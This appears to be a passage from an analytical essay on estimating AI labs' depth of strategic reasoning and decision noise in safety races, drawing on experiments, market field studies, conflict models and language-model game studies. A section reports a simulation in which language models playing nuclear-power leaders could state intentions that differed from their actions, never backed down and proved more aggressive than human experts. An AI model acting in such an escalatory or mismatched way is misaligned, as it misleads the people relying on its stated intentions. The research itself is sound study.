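Depth of reasoning can be even harder to infer from choices. In the race with p = 0.6 and a level-0 lab that tosses one coin, labs at levels 1, 2 and 10 all choose Unsafe, as does a lab in the unsafe Nash equilibrium. Even with a million observations of Unsafe, the analyst could rule out only level 0. Chicken is slightly more informative because odd levels play Safe and even levels race, but a game with two actions can't separate more than two levels, so levels 1 and 3 still look identical.

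Zhang and Sarkar (2026) state in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that a game can distinguish levels 0 to K only if players at each level choose a different action. Some games that researchers use to measure depth of reasoning don't meet this requirement. For example, in a negotiation over how to divide a pool of items, a level-1 player claims whatever level 0 leaves. A level-2 player claims whatever level 1 leaves, which is the same set of items that level 0 claimed.

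The 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, passes this test. Two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they request, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one unit less than the other. The natural level-0 request is 20, so level 1 requests 19, level 2 requests 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Zhang and Sarkar also designed a five-player version in which the requests from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a player can't find the right request just by continuing a downward pattern.

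A race with graded safety can reveal more about a team's level of reasoning than a choice between Safe and Unsafe. In the two-team race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman without information, teams at levels 1, 2 and 3 choose safety of 0.82, 0.70 and 0.62 when the anchor is safe. But inferring a team's level from its choice requires knowing the anchor. A team that chooses safety of about 0.6 could be at level 3 with a safe anchor (0.62) or at level 1 with a uniform one (0.59). Every choice of safety between 0.33 and 0.82 is the level-1 reply to some fixed anchor.

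Seeing the same team under different conditions can separate these explanations. Suppose enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. The level-3 team with a safe anchor moves to full safety. For the level-1 team with a uniform anchor, a new calculation gives the rate at which its payoff rises with its safety level s as

11/12 − 3s/4 − 3s²/2 + 7s³/6,

which is zero at about s = 0.75, so that is where it stops. Tong's traveller's dilemma experiment used the same idea when it changed the range of claims from round to round. Real developers don't run the same race repeatedly at different levels of enmity, and their rivals and technology change in the meantime.

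Noise can also look like shallow reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, fitted a level-k model in which players sometimes randomly pick an action other than their best response. The model's best estimate was that 18% of people were level 0, but the plausible range ran from 1% to 42%, because a level-0 player's choices look much like a strategic player's random mistakes.

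### Do laboratory estimates carry over?

An analyst who can't estimate the parameters for developers might borrow them from experiments. Wright and Leyton-Brown provide the broadest test of how well this works among ordinary people. They pooled 13,863 choices from ten experimental datasets, in which people played 142 two-player games without repetition. They fitted each model to about nine-tenths of the games, scored its predictions on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

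The best predictor among the five established models was quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994. Its players think zero, one or two steps ahead and respond noisily to what they expect. Neither noise nor limited depth predicted as well alone. QRE beat level-k and the cognitive hierarchy on some data sets and lost to them on others, including the pooled data. Another combination of the two, a cognitive hierarchy with the same λ for every player, predicted better still with only two parameters. Race models that add noise and limited depth separately, as in the sections above, may therefore miss effects that appear only when the two are combined.

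The parameter values generalized less well. Camerer, Ho and Chong's suggested average of 1.5 steps for the cognitive hierarchy, which the race calculations above also used, was much too high for the pooled data. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate the average at 0.70 to 0.76 in their analysis, although their introduction gives 0.51 to 0.59. One small data set did support a value near 1.4, while the four games with more than five actions gave about 0.2. Many researchers have simply taken this parameter from the literature, but changing it can have a large effect. In the two-lab race at p = 0.6, lowering the average from 1.5 to 0.73 raises the share of level-0 labs from 22% to 48% and the predicted Safe rate from 11% to 24%.

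Precision (λ) also varies between experiments. In the combined model, λ was about 0.20 per US cent, so a person would pick an option worth 20 cents more about 98% of the time. The λ of 0.011 that fitted the AI race experiment at 10% risk implies that people pick an option worth 20 pence more about 53% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two models treat beliefs differently, but differences in currency or beliefs can hardly explain such a wide gap. An analyst's results could therefore depend heavily on which experiment λ is taken from.

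Haile and colleagues report that tests holding the noise fixed across games have had mixed results. A single noise setting explained how claims in the traveller's dilemma changed with the penalty. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed distribution of noise in auctions, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution did poorly across different games. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber (2000) couldn't fit their asymmetric two-action games with the same λ for both players and proposed giving each player a separate one. This complicates models of a race between a large and a small developer, because the difference in their precision can determine which equilibrium the principal branch selects.

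Several researchers suspect that the noise changes with the size of the payoffs, which would matter a lot for AI. In the race experiment, the prize of 100 points was worth £2, so λ = 0.011 per point is 0.55 per pound. If that per-pound figure also held for a prize of £1 billion, a lab would practically always choose its best response. If people instead judge payoffs relative to the prize, λ times the prize would stay at about 1.1, and the lab would be as erratic as the participants, choosing Unsafe about 52% of the time at p = 0.6. No experiment has used stakes close to those needed to show which conversion is right.

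Depth is similarly uncertain. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber (2015) showed that people's strategic reasoning can differ from one game to another, as Kader and Lee (2025) point out in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. A level may therefore describe how a person plays a particular game more than it describes the person. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta treat depth as a choice and argue that people think further when more is at stake. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025) link both depth and precision to how complex a game is. The very high stakes and great complexity of an AI race probably push depth in opposite directions. It seems safer to treat the laboratory values as examples of what can happen than as estimates for a developer.

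### Estimates for language models

Language models are easier to study than AI labs because a researcher can run the same model through hundreds of games. Labs may also come to rely on the models for strategic advice. So far, estimates of the models' noise and depth of reasoning depend on the game at least as heavily as estimates for people do.

Kader and Lee asked each of six models for 100 answers to several versions of Nagel's number-guessing game and fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 4.4 steps of reasoning in the standard version, which has 11 players and a target of two-thirds of the average. Its average rose to 7.1 with two players and fell to 0.95 when the target was four-thirds of the average, which makes the equilibrium 100 instead of 0. With the same change of target, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning fell from 4.0 to zero. Kader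 and Lee suspect that the models' training data included many guessing games in which the numbers go down and few in which they go up. In a different family of two-player guessing games, o1-preview averaged 2.8 steps.

Zhang and Sarkar separated the ability to take many reasoning steps from the decision to take them. They told four newer models how deeply the opponent reasoned, up to level 9, and checked whether each model played exactly one level higher. In the modified 11–20 game, three models did so about 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 49% of the time, mostly because it stopped one level short against deeper opponents, although its individual best responses were correct. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves instead, accuracy stayed at 80% or more in the 11–20 game but was below 20% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game.

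A model that plays at level 2 in a race may be able to reason to level 10. It may expect its opponent to reason only to level 1, or it may have misread the opponent's record. The estimated level doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different predictions about how the model will play against a new rival.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives a reason to treat estimates of precision (λ) with caution. In a bluffing game where each player claims to hold a number and the other can challenge the claim, the fitted λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimates for models with usable data were all zero, with upper limits below 0.002. This is probably because the models usually cooperated while the formula for their payoffs favoured defection,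 and no positive λ fits such behaviour.

Even the bluffing estimates are hard to interpret. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated them from a stylised payoff formula that differs from the rules the models played under. A fixed bluffing rate for each model also predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did. Rewording the instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers from 8% to about 65% but hardly changed Claude Haiku's. An earlier release had also reported λ values for two models whose answers were mostly empty, so those values described the fixed move that the software had silently filled in for each missing answer.

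Sampling temperature affects the λ estimated from a language model's choices, a problem that doesn't arise with human subjects. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the system draws one word at random. Suppose a model answers in a single word and, at temperature 1, its log-odds of choosing Unsafe are λ times the payoff gap. At temperature T, they are λ times the gap divided by T. With λ = 0.1 and a gap of 16.7 points, the model chooses Unsafe 84% of the time at temperature 1, 97% at 0.5 and 70% at 2. An analyst who ignored temperature would estimate λ as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 respectively for the same model.

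The relation is less simple for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then affects every word it writes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran all their games at temperature 1 and treat their λ as specific to that setting. Depth of reasoning seems less sensitive to temperature. Kader and Lee found little change in depth between temperatures of 0.25 and 0.75. Teo (2026) reports in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, that raising the temperature of Qwen 2.5 models spread their choices more widely around a single level but did not produce the mixture of levels found among people.

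### What an analyst can say without an estimate

An analyst often needs to know only whether λ is above or below a threshold. At p = 0.6, a mostly-Safe QRE exists only if λ is at least 0.306. Suppose the analyst is confident that one option was worth at least 10 points more to a lab than another, and that labs in that position take the better option no more than 80% of the time. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so under logit noise λ is at most 1.39/10 = 0.139. This rules out the mostly-Safe QRE without an exact value for λ or the payoff gap, provided the noise in the observed decision is similar to the noise in the race.

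The analysis also doesn't need to assume a particular shape for the noise. At p = 0.6, monotonicity alone rules out Safe rates between 50% and 67.8%, so both labs are on the same side of this gap in every regular QRE, at any precision, even if their noise differs.

M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2021, also allows beliefs to be wrong. It predicts a set of choices and beliefs instead of a single point. Players must choose better actions more often, and their beliefs about the rival must rank their own actions in the same order as the rival's true behaviour does. At p = 0.6, a lab may expect its rival to be Safe 60% of the time when the true figure is 30%, because Unsafe is the better action either way. In this race, the permitted choices are the same as under monotonicity. In Chicken, M equilibrium rules out the case where two level-2 labs both race because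 each expects the other to be careful. Racing is the worse action when the rival is also racing, so the labs' beliefs rank the actions in the wrong order. M equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to disasters caused by seriously misjudging a rival.

A sensitivity range is less elegant but easier to use. If λ is between 0.01 and 0.1 per point, raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 in the two-policy race lowers predicted Unsafe play by 8 to 83 percentage points. The effect has the same direction throughout the range, but its size is almost entirely unknown. Agreement across values of λ also doesn't rule out an error they all share, since people in the experiment barely responded to that change in risk.

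For level-k, the assumption to vary is the level-0 anchor, which matters only at maximum risks between 0.515 and 0.921. Outside that range, regular QRE puts most play on the same action that every level above 0 chooses. But Nash equilibrium already gives a single answer there, so the estimates would be most useful at the intermediate risks where both outcomes are possible, and they are missing for those risks.

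## Estimates for companies and governments

AI labs and governments can't play the same game hundreds of times, as paid volunteers and language models can. Economists have still estimated depth of reasoning for real companies in at least three markets, and political scientists have fitted quantal response models to international crises. The company studies relied on data that are mostly missing for AI labs. The crisis studies fixed the amount of noise in advance, so they don't measure λ.

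### Three markets where researchers could measure depth

The best data come from the Texas electricity market. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) uses data on both companies' bids and their production costs. Each hour, companies offered to raise or lower their output at various prices, and the grid operator found the price at which supply matched demand. The study covers 99 early-evening auctions between August 2002 and January 2003 and models 12 companies, which owned 66% of the state's generating capacity.

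A company's best bid depends on how much business it would lose by charging more:

price − marginal cost = (amount sold − amount already promised) / (sales lost per $1 rise in price).

Suppose a company is selling 100 megawatts more than it has promised. If each extra dollar in its asking price would reduce its sales by 20 megawatts, it should ask for $5 above cost. If it wrongly thinks each dollar would reduce sales by only 5 megawatts, it asks for $20 above cost, which may be too high to make the sale.

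A level-0 company offers just enough to meet its existing contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company thinks all its modelled rivals do the same, so it underestimates the competition and bids too high. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and bid lower. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated what each company would have bid at every level from 0 to 20, then found the distribution of levels that best matched the real bids. They let the distribution vary with company size.

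The smallest company, about a ninth the size of the largest, had roughly a 50% chance of being level 0, 35% of being level 1 and 10% of being level 2. Only the largest companies behaved much as Nash equilibrium predicts. One small company had nearly 400 megawatts available but offered only 35. All but the largest could have earned more by best-responding to the bids their rivals had made three days earlier.

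A large nuclear plant shut down for about two months, which provided a further test of the model because it gave the remaining companies more power over prices. The three largest companies changed their bids in response, while the three smallest reacted only to changes in their own costs. Re-estimated without the data from this period, the model explained 56% of the variation in profits during the shutdown, compared with 25% for a model in which every company best-responds to its rivals' actual bids.

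*Who thinks about the competition?* (Goldfarb and Xiao, 2010; final version 2011) examines which US cities new telephone companies entered after a 1996 law opened local markets to competition. Its data cover 234 mid-sized cities but do not include costs. On average, 25 companies were licensed to operate in a city, and two of them did.

In Goldfarb and Xiao's model, a level-0 company enters any city that would be profitable without competitors. A level-1 company expects all its rivals to do this, so it usually stays out. A level-2 company expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 rivals. At the average depth they estimated, it believes that about 28% of its rivals are level 0. In an attractive city with 24 potential rivals, it therefore expects about seven to enter, while a level-1 company expects all 24.

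The estimated average was 2.59 steps of reasoning in 1998, with 7.5% of companies at level 0 and 19.4% at level 1. By 2002, after many companies had failed, the estimated average was 4.35. But by then companies could see where their rivals had already set up, so a model of simultaneous decisions fitted less well.

Since profits were unknown, a low entry rate could have meant either that competition was very damaging or that companies reasoned deeply about it. Goldfarb and Xiao separated these explanations by comparing companies in the same city. Level-0 companies are very likely to enter and level-1 companies very unlikely to, whereas companies at higher levels behave more alike. To link depth of reasoning to particular managers, they had to assume that a manager's experience and education affect profits only by helping the manager predict where competitors will go. They acknowledge that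 this is a strong assumption. In its favour, experience and education didn't predict which companies survived after controlling for the number of competitors in the cities they entered.

The third market is film. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) studied 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics until release. Suppose film quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and studios withhold everything below 50. Moviegoers who understand this expect a withheld film to have a quality of 25, so studios should show critics every film above 25. Repeating the argument leaves only the very worst films hidden.

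A level-0 moviegoer infers nothing from a missing review and expects an average film, so a level-1 studio withholds every below-average film from critics. Withheld films earned 6% to 35% more than reviewed films of similar quality, depending on the period and the measure of revenue, although the researchers caution that withholding them may not be the cause. An earlier draft of a companion paper, *To Review or Not to Review?*, covered 856 films and estimated that moviegoers take one to two steps of reasoning, about the same as people in laboratory experiments.

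### What a company's level means

A higher estimated level of reasoning doesn't always mean better judgment. Brown and colleagues estimated a far higher level for film studios than for moviegoers. The studios withheld few films from critics, as if they expected moviegoers to infer that a withheld film was bad, and so apparently passed up revenue. In 2006–2009 they withheld films about three times as often as in 2000–2005, and their estimated level fell. Brown and colleagues suggest that the studios were learning how little moviegoers infer. If so, the estimated level fell because the studios had become better at predicting their audience.

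A measured level of reasoning can also reflect incentives. Goldfarb and Xiao found lower levels at telephone companies owned by larger communications firms, even though the managers of those companies were more experienced on average. They think these managers were probably rewarded for fast growth while the parent company covered the losses. Entering a crowded market might then have been a sensible choice for the manager. An AI lab with a wealthy parent could have a low estimated level for the same reason.

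Hortaçsu and colleagues treat the levels in Texas as a summary of how each company was run. When they visited some of the companies in 2004, the large ones had trading floors, software for computing bids and several employees with doctorates. Staff at the small companies had less time for the auctions and didn't seem to think about how rivals would respond. The model fits a company with a level-1 theory of its rivals, but it would fit equally well if the company had nobody working on the question.

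The researchers estimate that raising the least sophisticated companies in the Texas market to the middle of the range would increase the market's efficiency by 9% to 16%, because cheap power plants would no longer stand idle. More sophistication doesn't bring the same benefit in AI races. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race with a safe anchor, each extra step of reasoning made two evenly informed teams less careful.

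### How AI labs compare

The next table sets out what the three studies had to work with and what an analyst of AI labs would have.

| | Telephone entry | Electricity bids | Film releases | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar decisions | 234 cities, dozens of companies | 99 auctions, 12 companies | 1,414 films | few |
| Payoffs | inferred from entry patterns | costs observed | revenue observed | mostly private |
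| Decisions not to act | visible through state licences | visible in the bids | visible | mostly hidden |
| Level-0 behaviour | ignores competitors | only meets its contracts | reads nothing into a missing review | unknown |

The last row may be the hardest to fill in for AI labs. In Texas, the researchers took their anchor from the companies that earned the smallest share of the profits available to them, which offered almost nothing beyond their contracts. They could also check alternatives against the bids. If level-0 companies had bid at cost, higher levels would have approached the best response from below, and the model could not have produced the very high bids that small companies made. Even so, Pakes (2017), discussing the study before publication, said that it required detailed, empirically untested assumptions. An analyst of labs would have to make such assumptions with much less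 data to check them against.

An estimate of how often companies or governments take an action must also count the times they could have taken it but didn't. Goldfarb and Xiao could count a company that stayed out of a city because its licence showed that it could have entered. Labs announce the models they release, and sometimes the ones they delay, but they have little reason to announce that they considered a delay and decided against it. An analyst who counted only announced delays might conclude that labs usually choose to delay, even if they had decided against it nine times out of ten.

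Labs do make some decisions fairly often, such as whether to publish safety test results each time they release a model. This puts them in much the same position as film studios. If customers read too little into missing results, labs can profit from leaving out the bad ones. Researchers could study this as Brown and colleagues studied films, if they could measure both a model's safety and its earnings. They would learn how labs think about customers, but labs may think quite differently about rivals in a race.

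### Pledges and pauses as evidence

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

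These statements look like evidence about how the labs reason, but the communication model applied earlier to the two-lab race shows how little they reveal. A lab might say it favours caution in any of these situations:

- It is at level 1 with a coin-toss anchor and puts its own maximum risk above 0.66. It intends to be Safe whatever it says.
- It is at level 2 and puts the risk at 0.6. It will keep its promise because it expects its rival to believe it.
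- It is at level 2 and puts the risk at 0.4. It will break its promise because it expects its rival to believe it.

The lab makes the same pledge in all three cases, so an observer would need to know its payoffs to infer its depth of reasoning from the pledge, and vice versa. The lab's later actions would distinguish the third case from the other two. But labs often keep their internal capabilities private, so outsiders might not find out for some time whether the lab had slowed down.

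The four leaders' statements were also not independent, since three of them came in response to the first. If n observations all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they provide about as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. For four statements with a correlation of 0.8, that is 4/3.4, or about 1.2. The true correlation is unknown, but treating the statements as four separate pieces of evidence probably overstates how much evidence there is.

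Actual pauses would be better evidence than pledges because a lab gives something up when it pauses. But a short pause that sacrifices little is weak evidence about λ. If pausing lowered a lab's payoff by half a point on the scale of the two-lab race, a lab with λ = 0.306, the minimum for a mostly-Safe QRE at p = 0.6, would pause 46% of the time. A much noisier lab with λ = 0.05 would pause 49% of the time.

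A pause after an accident is also hard to interpret, because the accident may have changed how the lab sees the payoffs. Suppose a lab expects its rival to be Safe half the time. Before the accident, it estimates its maximum risk at 0.5, which makes Safe 15.2 points worse than Unsafe. Afterwards, it estimates the risk at 0.8, which makes Safe 13.2 points better. An exact best responder would race before the accident and pause after it. A noisy lab with λ = 0.05 would race before it with probability 68% and pause after it with probability 66%, so it would do both 45% of the time.

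Seeing the pattern once therefore favours the exact lab over the noisy one by only about 2.2 to 1, and only if the analyst knows both risk estimates. Public anger or regulatory pressure could also have made racing less attractive without changing the lab's view of the danger. If a second lab then pauses, it may be responding to the same accident, to the first lab's pause, or to both. Standard quantal response assumes independent noise, so the two pauses would count as separate evidence.

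Observing only a few decisions makes the estimate imprecise, even if everything else is known. Suppose labs face ten unrelated decisions in which one option is worth 10 points more, and they choose it eight times. The 95% confidence interval for the rate at which they choose the better option runs from 44% to 97%, so λ could be anywhere from zero to about 0.37, above or below the 0.306 threshold. If they chose the better option in 80 of 100 decisions, the interval for λ would narrow to between 0.09 and 0.19, and the analyst could rule out a mostly-Safe QRE at p = 0.6.

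### Why models of international conflict don't measure λ

Political scientists have worked with similar data for decades, since crises between states are also rare and their payoffs unknown. Curtis Signorino's *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999) brought quantal response into this work by building it into the likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed history under different assumptions about payoffs.

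A two-step crisis shows the method. State A either makes a threat or leaves things as they are. If A makes a threat, B either gives in or resists. Let r be the probability that B resists. Then A's log-odds of making the threat are

λ × [r × (A's payoff from conflict) + (1 − r) × (A's payoff if B gives in) − (A's payoff from leaving things alone)],

and B's log-odds of resisting are λ times the difference between its payoffs from resisting and giving in. The researcher describes each payoff in terms of things that historians can measure, such as military strength or alliances, and gives each of these a weight. A computer then finds the weights that make the recorded crises most likely.

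Signorino showed with simulated data that ordinary logit analysis, which ignores how each side anticipates the other, can be badly misleading. He also used the method to re-examine a well-known model of war by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, and found at best modest support for it.

The method can't estimate λ because, as in the two-lab race, choices depend only on the product of λ and the payoffs. A second state's decisions don't help, since λ multiplies its payoffs too. Researchers therefore fix the variance of the noise at a convenient value and measure the payoffs relative to it. Goldfarb and Xiao, for example, set the variance of the random part of a telephone company's profit to 1.

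This doesn't affect the questions these studies usually address, such as whether an alliance matters more than a border, but it leaves no λ for states that could be used in an AI race model. An analyst could estimate one if part of the payoff were in known units. For example, if a study of sanctions included each government's expected loss in dollars, the weight on those dollars would be λ per dollar. The same approach would work for labs.

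Later studies also deal with private information. If B's noise reflects things that only B knows, B's response to a threat is harder to predict. If A has private information too, B should also consider what A's threat reveals about A's determination. Such signalling games often have several equilibria. In *Estimating Signaling Games in International Relations* (2021), Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco found that this can make estimation fail. In their simulations, the usual methods frequently failed to recover the true parameters however much data they had, even when the game that produced the data had only one equilibrium. They proposed better methods and applied them to economic sanctions. Estimating a model of an AI race at intermediate risk would involve the same problem, with far fewer cases.

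### Officials, wargames and simulated crises

Experiments can at least test the kind of people who make decisions for states. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck, David Victor and James Fowler measured patience and strategic reasoning in 92 members of the US policy elite and 509 students. Depth of reasoning varied within the policy elite, and participants who were better at anticipating others' responses tended to prefer treaties with more member countries.

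The same four researchers and Alex Hughes had 102 policy and business leaders play the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The leaders had an average of 21 years' experience, yet they were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers. It seems more likely that they disliked unfair offers than that they made mistakes, but an analyst who assumed they cared only about money would have treated the rejections as errors and estimated a low λ. Governments may likewise reject an AI agreement that would benefit them if it would benefit a rival much more.

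Neither experiment shows how such people would behave in a crisis. Wargames are meant to recreate one, and their organisers can recruit real officials with relevant training and run the game several times. But the players don't face the real stakes, and unless the organisers assign payoffs, an analyst still has to guess what the players were trying to achieve.

Language models make games much easier to repeat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasionally a random accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive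 one.

Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 3 Flash won 4. Deadlines had a large effect on these results. Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. A λ or level estimated from one type of game would probably have been wrong for the other, although the scenarios could differ in more than the deadline and the number of games is small.

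The tournament can't show what human leaders would do. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, and the evidence so far suggests that the adjustment would be large. He reports that Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, changed their behaviour readily when the scenario was reworded, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last problem is especially serious for work on level-k reasoning, which concerns players' beliefs about their opponents.

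Having players state a forecast before they act, as Payne did with models, would also be useful with human players. The forecasts let a researcher see whether a bad move came from a wrong belief or from a poor response to a correct one. Level-k reasoning attributes such moves to wrong beliefs and quantal response attributes them to noise, but researchers often can't distinguish the two using choices alone. Records of real deliberations could serve the same purpose. The recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis run to about 260,000 words, Payne notes, so even a single crisis can leave a lot of evidence about what the decision-makers expected.

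### Whether an organisation has one λ or one level

All these models treat a company or a state as a single player. Goldfarb and Xiao couldn't separate a company's depth of reasoning from its manager's, because each company had only one manager in the industry's first year. In Texas, the companies' bidding staff changed little during the study, which may be why a fixed level of reasoning worked well.

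The way an organisation makes decisions can change its apparent precision. Suppose five committee members each pick the better of two options 60% of the time, independently of each other. A majority vote picks the better option 68% of the time, or 79% with 15 members. In log-odds, the five-person committee is about 1.9 times as precise as one member, and the 15-person committee is about 3.2 times as precise. If the members all defer to the same chief executive, the gain disappears.

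Other decision rules produce behaviour that no λ can describe, even when quantal response describes each person in the lab perfectly well. If racing pays more and each of the five members favours it 60% of the time, but any one of them can veto it, the lab races only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Under quantal response, it would race more than half the time. A lab is more likely to act than any one of its teams if each of five teams can start a dangerous training run on its own. If each does so by mistake 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will.

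A lab may also have no single depth of reasoning. One group may decide how fast to train models, another when to release them and a third what to promise in public, and each may have a different idea of what rivals will do. Hortaçsu and colleagues assume in their merger calculations that a small company's plants immediately gain a large company's sophistication when the large company takes over their bidding. This implies that the level of reasoning belongs to whoever makes the decision. If so, an estimate based on a lab's product releases would be of little use for predicting how its leaders would respond to a proposed pause.

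### A study that could narrow the range

A better study of labs would start with a confidential register of decisions. Several labs would agree in advance on what counts as a decision, such as whether to release a finished model now or test it for another month. An outside body would record every decision, including those to carry on as planned, which would give researchers the total number of decisions that is currently missing. If five labs each recorded 20 decisions, the study would have 100, though these would provide less information than 100 independent decisions if the labs' decisions were closely related.

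Before each decision, the people responsible would write down their options, how much money they expected to gain or lose from each, and how likely they thought each rival was to do the same. Researchers could use the forecasts to check whether these beliefs were accurate, and stating the payoffs in money would give λ a unit. The register would also name who decided and by what rule, so that researchers could make separate estimates for release teams and boards. People might change their answers to look responsible, so the outside body would need to compare the figures with budgets and internal messages.

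Researchers would then wait for an event that changes one lab's incentives but not its rival's, as the nuclear shutdown did in Texas. A new liability rule in one lab's home country might do this. To illustrate what researchers could learn, a new calculation for the two-lab race keeps lab B's maximum risk at 0.6 and raises lab A's from 0.6 to 0.95, at which point A should be Safe whatever B does. The table shows how often B would be Safe.

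| How lab B decides | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, coin-toss anchor | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 and above | 0% | 100% |
| Logit QRE, λ = 0.01 | 48% | 49% |
| Logit QRE, λ = 0.1 | 16% | 73% |

A level-1 lab doesn't respond to the change, because it thinks its rival is choosing at random. Before the change, levels 1 and 2 were indistinguishable. A very noisy lab hardly responds either, but its choices are mixed before and after the change, unlike the level-1 lab's. The test still wouldn't separate level 2 from level 3 or from Nash equilibrium. The change would also have to be large. If A's risk rose only to 0.75, a level-2 B would switch to Safe, but a level-3 B would not, because it would expect A to keep racing.

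Researchers should set aside some of the decisions before fitting the models and use them to test the predictions, as Hortaçsu and colleagues did with the shutdown. The models would have to predict those decisions better than two simple alternatives, a fixed rate of caution for each lab and a best response to what rivals actually did.

For governments, a register of real decisions is much less likely, and the best substitute is probably a series of games with officials. They would play first alone and then in their usual teams. The researchers would set the payoffs, and players would state their forecasts before each move. Comparing the two rounds would show how far a team's λ and level differ from those of its members. Language models could help find flaws in the games beforehand, but their moves shouldn't count as data about governments. The prizes would be tiny compared with the stakes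 of an AI race, so researchers should run the games at several prize levels and report how λ changes between them. If it changed a lot, they would have little basis for applying the estimates to a real race.
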